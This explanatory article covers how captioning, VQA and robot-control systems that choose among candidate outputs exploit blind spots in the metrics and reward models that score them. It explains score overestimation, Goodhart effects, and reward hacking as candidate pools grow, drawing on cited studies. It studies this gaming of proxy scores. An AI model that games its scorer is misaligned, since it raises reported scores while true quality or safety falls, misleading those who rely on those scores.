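# How systems that select among candidate captions and answers exploit the metrics that score them

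## How a system chooses among candidate captions and answers

Image captioning systems describe a picture in words, and visual question answering (VQA) systems answer questions about a picture. Both often produce several candidate outputs and return the one that a scoring function rates highest. The scoring function is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. If it does not penalise a certain kind of error, choosing by its scores favours candidates that contain that error. The system's score can then rise while the quality of its captions or answers stays the same or falls.

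### The two tasks

A picture has many correct captions. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) collected fifty descriptions of each of 1,000 photographs, every one from a different person. For a picture of a long-haired cow, one person wrote "A cow is standing in a field" and another wrote "A furry animal with horns roams on the range". Both are right, but they share no nouns or verbs.

VQA is a narrower task. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gathered about 760,000 questions, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" In the open-ended form, the system writes its own answer, usually a single word. In the multiple-choice form, it only has to pick one of 18 options supplied with the question. These include the answer that most people gave, guesses by people who had not seen the picture, the ten most common answers in the dataset ("yes", "2", "white" and so on) and correct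 answers to unrelated questions. The wrong options are called decoys.

### The selection pipeline

Write $x$ for the input, which is the image and, in VQA, the question as well. Selection then runs as follows.

1. A source supplies the candidate pool $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The source may be one model that produces $N$ different outputs, several models, a search through existing captions, or a list of options.
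2. A scorer gives each candidate a number, $s(x, y_i)$.
3. The system returns the candidate with the highest number, $y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} s(x, y_i)$.
4. An evaluator, which may be a metric, a benchmark or a human judge, grades $y^*$.

Some authors state the third step as a search for the candidate with the lowest expected loss. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that this candidate also has the highest expected gain, because a loss is a gain with its sign reversed.

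When a single model supplies all the candidates, the procedure is called best-of-N. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term both for systems with a scoring function and for systems with a second model as judge. One reason for the procedure's popularity, reported in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), is that drawing several video captions and keeping the one that a learned scorer rated best worked better than using the same computation for critiques and revisions.

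A common way to choose among sampled VQA answers is majority vote, which scores each answer by the number of samples that gave it. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) points out that the model uses the image when it generates each answer, but the vote only counts answers and doesn't check them against the image.

*Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a captioner for satellite and aerial photographs that follows the four steps exactly. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, writes ten captions of a photograph. An image generator makes a picture from each caption. Another network measures how closely each picture resembles the original photograph, and the system returns the caption whose picture came closest. Chen and colleagues call this measure ReconScore,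 and they also use it to grade the caption the system returns.

### Selection score, reported score and true quality

The pipeline involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The selection score, $s(x, y^*)$, is the score the system used to choose the output $y^*$. The reported score is the evaluator's grade for the same output. Both are proxies for true quality, which is whether the caption is accurate and readable, or whether the answer is right because of what the image shows.

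The satellite captioner is evaluated with ReconScore, the same metric it uses to choose among candidate captions. With one caption per photograph, and so no selection, the average ReconScore on a set of images of Sydney was 83.32. With ten captions to choose from, it was 85.67. The rise is weak evidence of better captions, because the highest of ten scores will on average beat a single score whatever the metric measures. Chen and colleagues therefore had three scorers each pick a caption from the pool and asked experts to choose the best of the picks without knowing which scorer had made each one. ReconScore's pick matched the experts' choice in 50% of cases, slightly more often than that of CLIPScore (45%), which measures image-text similarity, and well ahead of that of METEOR (29%), which compares words. The comparison did not include a caption drawn at random from the pool, so it does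 not show how much selection improved on no selection.

The usual precaution is to grade outputs with a different metric from the one used to select them. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, a study of machine translation, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape outputs and to grade them. They include related metrics because metrics with similar training data and design can share errors, which makes one a poor check on the other.

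True quality is the least well defined of the three quantities. Vedantam and colleagues observed that the description people like best is often not the one most similar to what people typically write, and designed their metric to measure that similarity. A caption can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other even when the scorer makes no mistake.

### Kinds of scorer

Fixed metrics apply a hand-written rule, such as counting shared words, while learned metrics compute scores with a trained model. Learned metrics include similarity models, which place images and texts in a common space and measure how close they are, and reward models, which learn from people's or machines' preferences between pairs of responses.

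Scorers also differ in what they compare the caption with. A reference-based metric uses captions that people wrote for the same image, while a reference-free metric compares the caption with the image directly. The two distinctions do not coincide, since some learned metrics still need human captions.

Four metrics recur in the literature. The last column of the table shows how well each agrees with expert ratings of captions on the Flickr8k photograph collection, as compiled in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025). The values are rank correlations, where 100 means the same order as the experts, 0 means no relation and −100 means the reverse order.

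| Metric | How it scores a caption | Kind | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Share of its words and short word sequences that occur in the human captions, with a penalty for brevity | Fixed, reference-based | 30.8 |
| CIDEr | Similarity of its word sequences to those of the human captions, with more weight on rare ones | Fixed, reference-based | 43.9 |
| SPICE | Overlap between its objects, attributes and relations and those in the human captions | Fixed, reference-based | 44.9 |
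| CLIPScore | Closeness of caption and image according to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images | Learned, reference-free | 51.2 |

(The BLEU figure is for BLEU-4, the version that counts sequences of up to four words.)

These figures depend on which captions were tested. When Chen and colleagues had experts rank captions of aerial photographs, many of them long descriptions from recent models, CLIPScore still agreed somewhat with the experts (25.8), but CIDEr scored −43.6 and every other reference-based metric they tested was also negative. The experts were instructed to value completeness and detail, but the dataset's human captions are short, so a metric that compares wording with those captions penalises what the experts were looking for.

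Fixed metrics have gaps that their designers knew about. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) warn in *SPICE* that a system could raise its SPICE score with captions that get the objects and relations right but ignore grammar, because the metric does not measure fluency. Learned metrics have less predictable gaps. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) tested the metric on pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" in place of "bicycle". It rated the true caption higher in 87% of pairs, which is a good result for a metric that needs no human captions, but it got about one pair in eight wrong.

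### How benchmarks grade answers

Open-ended VQA needs a rule for deciding when an answer counts as right. Agrawal and colleagues collected answers to each question from ten people. If $n$ of them gave the system's answer, its accuracy is

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right),$$

so three matches earn full marks. VQA's *Results Format Overview*, which documents the official scoring code, adds a refinement. The code leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the rule to the other nine and averages the ten results. An answer that one person gave then earns 0.3, two people 0.6, three people 0.9, and four or more people 1. Before it compares answers, the code converts them to lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits.

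The rule measures agreement with people, which is close to correctness but not the same. If six people answer "yes" and four answer "no", both answers get full marks.

Matching strings can also make a system look worse than it is. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly named the airline on a jet as "Air France" but got no credit because the benchmark's stored answer was "Airfrance". They had a language model re-examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong, and checked a sample of its judgments against human ones. On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, 28% to 48% of the supposed errors were acceptable answers, depending on the model tested. On a set of machine-written questions about charts, at most 4% were. A system that selects answers in the expected format could therefore gain several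 points on ST-VQA without reading text any more accurately.

Exact matching fails for longer answers. *VISTAQA* (2026) reports that exact matching agreed with human graders on 52% of 250 responses, close to chance, while the language model GPT-5.4 agreed with them on 93%. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) accepts exact matches as correct and has three language models vote on the rest. This fixes most of the formatting problem, but it makes the evaluator a learned scorer with errors of its own.

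### A worked example

Anderson and colleagues print a photograph of two women and five captions that people wrote for it. According to the captions, the women are sitting at a white table in a small store and smiling for the photograph. Suppose a system has to choose among three candidate captions, invented for this example.

The first scorer measures word overlap. It ignores small words such as "a" and "at" and computes the share of the candidate's remaining words that appear anywhere in the five human captions. The second scorer breaks each candidate into simple statements. It adds a point for each statement that the human captions support, allowing for synonyms, and subtracts a point for each statement they do not support. The last column shows how a person who cares first about accuracy and then about detail would rank the candidates.

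| Candidate | Word overlap | Statements | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two ladies are seated at a white table in a shop | 3 of 6 = 0.50 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 |
| B. Two people at a table | 2 of 3 = 0.67 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| C. Two women photograph a small store | 5 of 5 = 1.00 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 |

The overlap scorer picks C, which is false. The women are posing for a photograph, not taking one. But "women", "photograph" and "store" all occur in the human captions, and the scorer has no way to register who is doing what. It also marks A down for "ladies", "seated" and "shop", which are correct. (A system in use would have no human captions of a new picture. It would have to compare candidates with one another, or with captions of similar pictures, and the same problem would arise.)

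A blind spot is a kind of error that a scorer fails to penalise, or even rewards. Metric exploitation is a gain in score that comes from errors of the scorer or the evaluator rather than from better outputs. It doesn't require intent, since a system can exploit a metric just by picking the candidate with the highest score. Suppose the system would have returned B without selection. Selection by word overlap replaces B, which is vague, with C, which is false, and raises the overlap score from 0.67 to 1.00. Selection by statements replaces B with A, which is a better caption, and raises the statement score from 2 to 4. Someone who saw only the score used for selection would see an improvement in both cases. Grading C with the statement scorer, which was not used to choose it, would reveal the loss, because C scores 1 and B scores 2.

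A system can exploit a scorer's errors only if they lead the scorer to rank first a candidate that isn't the best. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example of a harmless error, a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also bases its formal definition on ranking, and calls a stand-in measure hackable if it ever ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order to the true goal.

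It is easy to make real metrics rank a false caption above a faithful one. Chen and colleagues rewrote human captions of aerial images, producing one version that kept the meaning but changed the words and another that kept nearly all the words but made one detail false. The false versions averaged 437.6 on CIDEr, and the faithful ones averaged 11.4. This test is harsh for word-based metrics, because the false captions were near-copies of the text used for comparison. CLIPScore, which does not use that text, still scored the false captions slightly higher, at 74.9 against 74.0.

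Selecting among candidates can also improve the captions themselves. In *Adjudicated Captioning*, Tran, Doan and colleagues (2026) left an existing captioning model unchanged and added image-text scorers, first to filter the example captions the model draws on and then to choose among its 20 finished candidates. CIDEr rose from 108.0 to 117.6, and the final choice among candidates accounted for 4.5 of the 9.6 points. With the whole system in place, the share of captions mentioning an object found in none of the human captions fell from 13.3% to 7.8%. The total number of objects mentioned dropped by only 3%, so naming fewer objects does not explain the improvement. CIDEr and the object measure rely on the same human captions, so they are not fully independent, but a scorer that merely favoured familiar phrasing would be unlikely to reduce unsupported objects this much.

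Selection at run time leaves the model unchanged and can return only what the model has already produced, so a flawed output that scores well does harm only when it appears in the candidate pool. Wahi notes that training the model on the same scorer can make outputs common that were once too rare to appear in any practical pool.

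## Why the top-scoring candidate tends to be overrated

A candidate can rank first in a pool because it is good or because its score is too high, and usually both contribute. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality on average, even when the scorer is right on average across the pool. The amount of overstatement depends on the size and distribution of the scorer's errors and on the number of candidates.

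### Quality plus error

Write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$s_i = q_i + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its true quality and $e_i$ is the scorer's error. Suppose that quality and error vary independently among the candidates for one image, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the top score averages $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.50$.

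Quality and error have the same spread and count equally towards the score, so on average each supplies 1.25 of the 2.50 gain in score. Selection with the noisy scorer therefore improves the output by only half as much as the score indicates. Selection from the same pool with an error-free scorer would have improved it by 1.77.

For unequal spreads, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$:

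$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu_q + (s - \mu_q - \mu_e)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of quality and error. If $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the selected candidate has expected quality

$$\mu_q + m_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

The same expression with $q$ and $e$ swapped gives its expected error. Since $m_N$ rises slowly, from 1.77 at $N = 16$ to 2.34 at 64 and 2.83 at 256, extra candidates add less and less to the gain. Improving the scorer often helps more than adding candidates. Halving the standard deviation of the error raises the gain at $N = 16$ from 1.25 to 1.58. Reaching 1.58 with the original scorer would take about 48 candidates.

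The spreads in these formulas are measured within a single pool. A scorer may agree well with human ratings across a dataset because it separates good descriptions of some images from bad descriptions of others, and still be poor at ordering ten similar captions of one image. The formulas also assume that candidates are independent, but sixteen near-copies of a caption offer much less choice than sixteen different ones.

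### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but less rare under a heavy-tailed one, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A candidate with a very high score is therefore probably good and somewhat overrated if errors are normal, but probably ordinary with an enormous error if they are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for a system that accepts any output whose score passes a threshold. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back to that of unselected ones. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. Best-of-N behaves similarly, because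 a larger pool has a higher top score.

The same authors examined two reward models for text. One model's scores for 16,000 chat model responses looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. This evidence is indirect because they observed scores, not errors. They also expect that errors in practice are not independent of quality.

### A systematic blind spot

Error that is independent of quality can at worst cancel the benefit of selection, even if it is heavy-tailed. A blind spot can do more harm because it links high scores to low quality. Caption C in the worked example illustrates this, since it is false but built entirely from words in the human captions.

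Suppose that 1% of a model's captions have a flaw that makes the scorer rate them above all others. A pool of $N$ independent captions contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.99^N,$$

and whenever it does, the system returns a flawed caption. The table combines this with the earlier model of quality and error. It assumes that a flawed caption is one standard deviation worse than the average caption, which has quality 0.

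| Candidates | Chance of returning a flawed caption | Expected quality without the blind spot | Expected quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.00 | −0.77 |

As the number of candidates grows, the system's average score keeps rising. Quality also rises while flawed captions are mostly absent from the pool, but it falls as they become hard to avoid. With 256 candidates, the system does worse than if it had returned its first caption.

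An ordinary test of the scorer would barely reveal its blind spot. Without the blind spot, the scorer puts 75% of random pairs of captions in the right order. Only about 2% of pairs include a flawed caption, so the blind spot lowers that figure to about 74%. A scorer that is good on average can still select badly, because a test on random pairs gives each caption equal weight, while selection depends only on the top of the ranking, where overrated captions collect.

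Tests of a reward model can also mislead when they use pairs of responses unlike those it will have to judge. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models for text and measured how often each ordered two responses correctly. The one trained entirely on responses from an existing dataset was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset, but on 59% of pairs from the language model whose outputs it would have to judge.

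### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N changes the probability that the system returns each output. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability, averaged over the outputs that the system returns.

For scores without ties, the factor is easy to find. Let $F$ be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. That output comes top if the other $N-1$ candidates all score lower, which has probability $F^{N-1}$, and it can occupy any of the $N$ places in the pool. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by $N F^{N-1}$, a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states in more general form. Averaging the logarithm gives

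$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.84 at $N = 16$ and 4.55 at $N = 256$. When outputs can tie or repeat, it is an upper bound and may be far above the true value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound from the probability the model assigns to each output. If a model gives each answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, selection can at most double the probability of either answer, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for any number of candidates.

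The factor $N F^{N-1}$ is never larger than $N$. A flaw present in 1% of outputs can therefore appear in at most 16% of those selected from pools of 16, which is close to the 15% in the table. Small pools limit the damage from any rare flaw, including flaws that nobody has discovered.

The formula depends on $N$ but not on the scorer. A perfect scorer and a useless one move the output equally far, so the divergence measures how strongly selection acts, not whether it improves anything. It does limit the possible improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At $N = 16$ that is 1.92 standard deviations, a little above the 1.77 that an error-free scorer achieves.

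### What a perfectly accurate scorer guarantees

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scorer, meaning one that ranks all outputs in the same order as true quality, is optimal for best-of-N. The candidate it scores highest is the best in the pool, so no other scorer could choose better. This holds for every $N$, and extra candidates never lower expected quality because adding to a pool cannot make its best member worse.

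"Perfectly accurate" here means that the scorer orders every possible pair of outputs correctly for the given input. The sizes of the scores don't matter, so the scorer may compress large differences in quality or exaggerate small ones. But the guarantee doesn't hold for a scorer that is right on 99% of pairs, because the remaining 1% may all involve the top-scoring candidates. The theorem also assumes that a single true ordering exists, which is doubtful for captions because one reader may want detail and another brevity.

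### Measurements with growing pools

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022, with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its ratings as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as scorers. They then increased the number of candidates and recorded how the large model rated each scorer's choice.

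The rating first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and only then tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$, where it still held.

Independent normal error cannot explain why quality falls under strong selection, because under that model expected quality always rises with the score. The proposed explanation is that strong selection finds outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer that has learned to associate length with quality keeps rewarding length even when extra words no longer help. Larger scorers had smaller values of $\beta$, so selecting with them lost less quality.

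Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models as simulated annotators, reversed some of their preferences at random and trained scorers on the result. Best-of-N kept improving when no labels were reversed, but with 25% reversed it improved only up to about $N = 16$ and then got worse. Although the reversals are random, a scorer trained on a limited number of them presumably learns some as real preferences and repeats those mistakes in every pool.

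People labeling real preference data disagree at about that rate, according to Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. However, the turning point of 16 is specific to this experiment, which used a single 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 instructions for preference labels. Selection also still helped after the decline. Even with 1,024 candidates and noisy labels, simulated judges preferred the selected response to a reference model's response 45.0% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the model without selection.

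A model often stands in for true quality in these experiments, which leaves some doubt about what fell. Questions with known answers remove it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a reward model choose among solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at $N = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. (A pessimistic rule, which lowers the scores of unusual responses, prevented most of the decline.)

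### A test with controlled errors

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues inserted the scorer's errors themselves, so they could measure the effect of those errors directly. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tasks came from LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which the arm must handle objects correctly and avoid obstacles and human hands.

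At each decision the model proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the next five steps of each and scored them, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The experimenters disturbed this simulator either by adding random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot then carried out the chosen movements in an undisturbed simulator. It attempted each of 60 task cases ten times.

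With one candidate, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. With 75 candidates and an undisturbed scorer, it completed 49.8% safely and broke a rule in 4.5%. With the disturbed scorers, these figures averaged 47.0% and 9.1%. Selection still helped, but most of the reduction in rule violations disappeared.

Results clearly worsened on some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near human hands, where the scorer's predictions exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% at $N = 30$ to 70% at $N = 75$, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, which makes the drop look more typical than it is. When they increased the number of attempts per task from 10 to 18, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%.

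They also counted decisions where the scorer predicted no violation but the chosen movement caused one. As $N$ grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. With position errors, they discarded every candidate the scorer predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest, but unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may come from 268 difficult decisions they left out at $N = 5$ because no candidate looked safe. As in the blind-spot table, a larger pool contains more candidates whose faults the scorer cannot detect.

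Khattar and colleagues then had the system draw a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta s_i/\sigma)$, instead of always taking the top one. Here $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a pool, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' formula. At $\beta = 0$ every candidate has an equal chance, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. The table gives the results at $N = 75$ with the setting that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each kind of error.

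| Error in the scorer | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, softer rule | Violations, top score | Violations, softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions ($\beta = 2$) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak ($\beta = 16$) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong ($\beta = 8$) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

All the differences favour the softer rule, but they are small, and each completion rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The highlighted settings are also among the better of the four that the study tried on the same tasks, so their results are likely to be somewhat overrated too. At $\beta = 0.5$ most of the benefit of selection disappeared, because the system ignored useful information in the scores.

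### When more candidates help

Adding candidates helps when the scorer's errors are modest and unrelated to quality, or when candidates that exploit its harmful blind spots are too rare to appear in the pool. Both conditions are easier to meet with small pools, which is why the curves above usually rise before they fall. The model must also produce some candidates better than its average.

The useful size of a pool also depends on how much the scorer has learned. Aouad and colleagues analyse a scorer trained on $M$ comparisons between responses, where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. In their model, selection can raise average quality by at most

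$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\mathrm{KL}},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term in the braces grows with the number of candidates, and the second grows with the amount of training data. Once the first exceeds the second, a larger pool cannot raise the limit, because the scorer does not have enough information to identify better candidates.

They tested the role of training data using scorers trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, pools of up to 8,192 responses, and a large reward model as the standard of quality. Each scorer's best result at any pool size improved roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The theory predicts this curve, although for the smallest scorers a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. On either curve the returns diminish quickly, because each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

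## Choosing the caption that agrees most with the others

Consensus selection picks the candidate caption that is most similar, on average, to the other candidates for the same picture. A caption with unusual content scores badly, whether the content is wrong or more detailed.

### The rule and its justification

The system first measures the similarity $u(y_i, y_j)$ of every candidate to every other. It then gives each candidate its average similarity as a score,

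$$s(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j),$$

and returns the candidate with the highest score.

The general form of this rule is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, start from an ideal, the candidate with the highest expected similarity to a text $r$ that a person would write:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{\text{human}}}\left[u(y_i, r)\right].$$

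Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$, the distribution of captions that people would write for a given picture. MBR decoding puts the model's own distribution in its place and estimates the expectation from captions $r_1, \dots, r_M$ that the model produces:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y_i, r_j).$$

Usually the candidates themselves serve as $r_1, \dots, r_M$, which gives the first formula again. If $u$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a majority vote.

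This justification holds only if the model's captions resemble those that people would write and similarity to a typical human caption is a good guide to quality. The second condition can fail even when the first holds exactly.

Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that the selected candidate is the pool's medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Finding the medoid of 64 candidates takes 4,032 comparisons if each is compared with every other. Their method compares each candidate with a few others, drops the worse half, and repeats with more comparisons for those that remain. It made selection roughly four to eight times faster with little loss in score.

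### A four-caption example

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a hat riding a brown horse along a beach, past a pier, and a model produces the four captions below. The similarity of two captions is twice the number of words they share, divided by their combined number of words, ignoring small words such as "a" and "on".

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A man riding a horse | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
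| B. A man riding a brown horse on a beach | 0.75 | – | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| C. A man in a hat riding a horse past a pier | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| D. A man riding a camel at sunset | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.44 | – | 0.49 |

The false caption, D, ranks last, but the winner is A, the least informative of the three true captions. B and C each include two correct details that no other caption mentions, and these details make them less similar to the other captions.

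A short calculation shows when a detail pays. Let a candidate have $c$ words, of which $m$ on average also appear in another caption, and let the other captions have $L$ words each. Its average similarity is $2m/(c+L)$. Adding a word that appears in a share $p$ of the other captions changes this to $2(m+p)/(c+L+1)$, which is an improvement only if

$$p > \frac{m}{c+L}.$$

The right-hand side is half the candidate's current average similarity. An extra word therefore raises caption A's average only if it appears in more than about 35% of the other captions. "Brown" appears in one of the three, so adding it to A would lower the average from 0.690 to 0.685, even though the horse is brown.

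In *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) describe this choice as a trade-off between risk and reward. "A red car" is better than "a car" if the car is red, but much worse if it is blue. When the candidates disagree about details, the safest caption omits those details.

The numbers in the table do not depend on the photograph. If the man were riding a camel, every similarity would stay the same, so consensus selection would still return A, which would now be false. The only caption with the right animal would still rank last.

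### CIDEr and CIDEr-D

The result of consensus selection depends on how the system measures similarity. A common choice for captions is CIDEr, the metric of Vedantam and colleagues. It compares n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from one to four. The original version first reduces words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". It then gives each n-gram $k$ in a caption $c$ the weight

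$$g_k(c) = \frac{h_k(c)}{\sum_l h_l(c)}\ \log\frac{|I|}{d_k}.$$

Here $h_k(c)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the caption, $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset, and $d_k$ is the number of images with that n-gram in at least one human caption. The logarithm is zero for an n-gram that appears in the human captions for every image and grows as the n-gram becomes rarer, so "giraffe" gets a large weight and "a" gets almost none.

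The weights of all n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $g^n(c)$. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between the candidate's vector and that of each human caption $s_1, \dots, s_m$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if the captions have no n-grams in common. The score is the average over the human captions and the four lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c, S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

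In consensus selection, the other candidates take the place of the human captions.

CIDEr is much better at detecting a caption of the wrong picture than at ranking two reasonable captions of the right one. Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two captions was more similar to other people's captions of the same image. CIDEr scored the same caption higher in 99.7% of cases when one of two human captions described a different image, but in only 71.8% when both described the right image and 72.2% when both were written by machines. Choosing among candidate captions for one picture mostly involves these harder comparisons.

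The designers also expected systems to exploit the metric. They had noticed that the original formula sometimes gave higher scores to long captions that repeated words likely to match. Their revised version, CIDEr-D, replaces the inner part of the formula with

$$\frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\ \frac{\min\left(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\right)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert},$$

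where $l$ is the length of a caption in words and $\sigma = 6$. The exponential penalises a difference in length. A candidate six words longer than a human caption loses 39% of its similarity to it, and one twelve words longer loses 86%. A system could get round this penalty by repeating words until the caption reached the right length, so the minimum limits the credit for repetition. CIDEr-D also drops the stemming step, so that wrong word forms no longer earn credit. The factor of 10 only changes the scale.

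CIDEr-D ranks captions much as the original CIDEr does, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The revisions deal with word forms, length and repetition, but the metric still compares a caption only with other text, not with the image. A near-copy of a human caption with one false detail can therefore score very well, as Chen and colleagues' altered captions of aerial images did.

### Captions copied from similar pictures

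Devlin, Gupta and colleagues tested consensus selection on a system that cannot write captions and instead reuses ones people wrote for other photographs. It draws them from the training set of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, which has 82,783 images with five human captions each. For a new photograph, the system finds the most similar training photographs, pools their captions and returns the one that agrees most with the others.

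To find similar photographs, the system used a neural network trained first to recognise objects and then to predict common caption words. The version that measured caption similarity with CIDEr pooled 400 captions from 80 photographs. It compared each candidate only with the 200 captions most similar to it, because including the outliers in the pool gave worse results.

The system did well on COCO's test images. The table compares it with the strongest of the seven captioning systems and with captions that people wrote for the same images. METEOR, the third metric, also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches.

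| Source of captions | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus among copied captions | 27.9 | 0.886 | 23.7 |
| Strongest generating system | 29.1 | 0.912 | 24.7 |
| People | 21.7 | 0.854 | 25.2 |

Selection accounts for much of the copying system's BLEU score. On validation images, a random caption from the single most similar photograph scored 11.2, while consensus selection with BLEU as the similarity function scored 26.0. Switching the similarity function to CIDEr lowered BLEU slightly, to 25.1, but raised CIDEr from 0.85 to 0.90. Each version did better on the metric it used for selection. For one photograph, selection with BLEU returned "A bedroom with a bed and a couch", while selection with CIDEr returned "A hotel room with two beds and a table". CIDEr's extra weight on rare n-grams appears to partly offset the tendency to choose generic captions.

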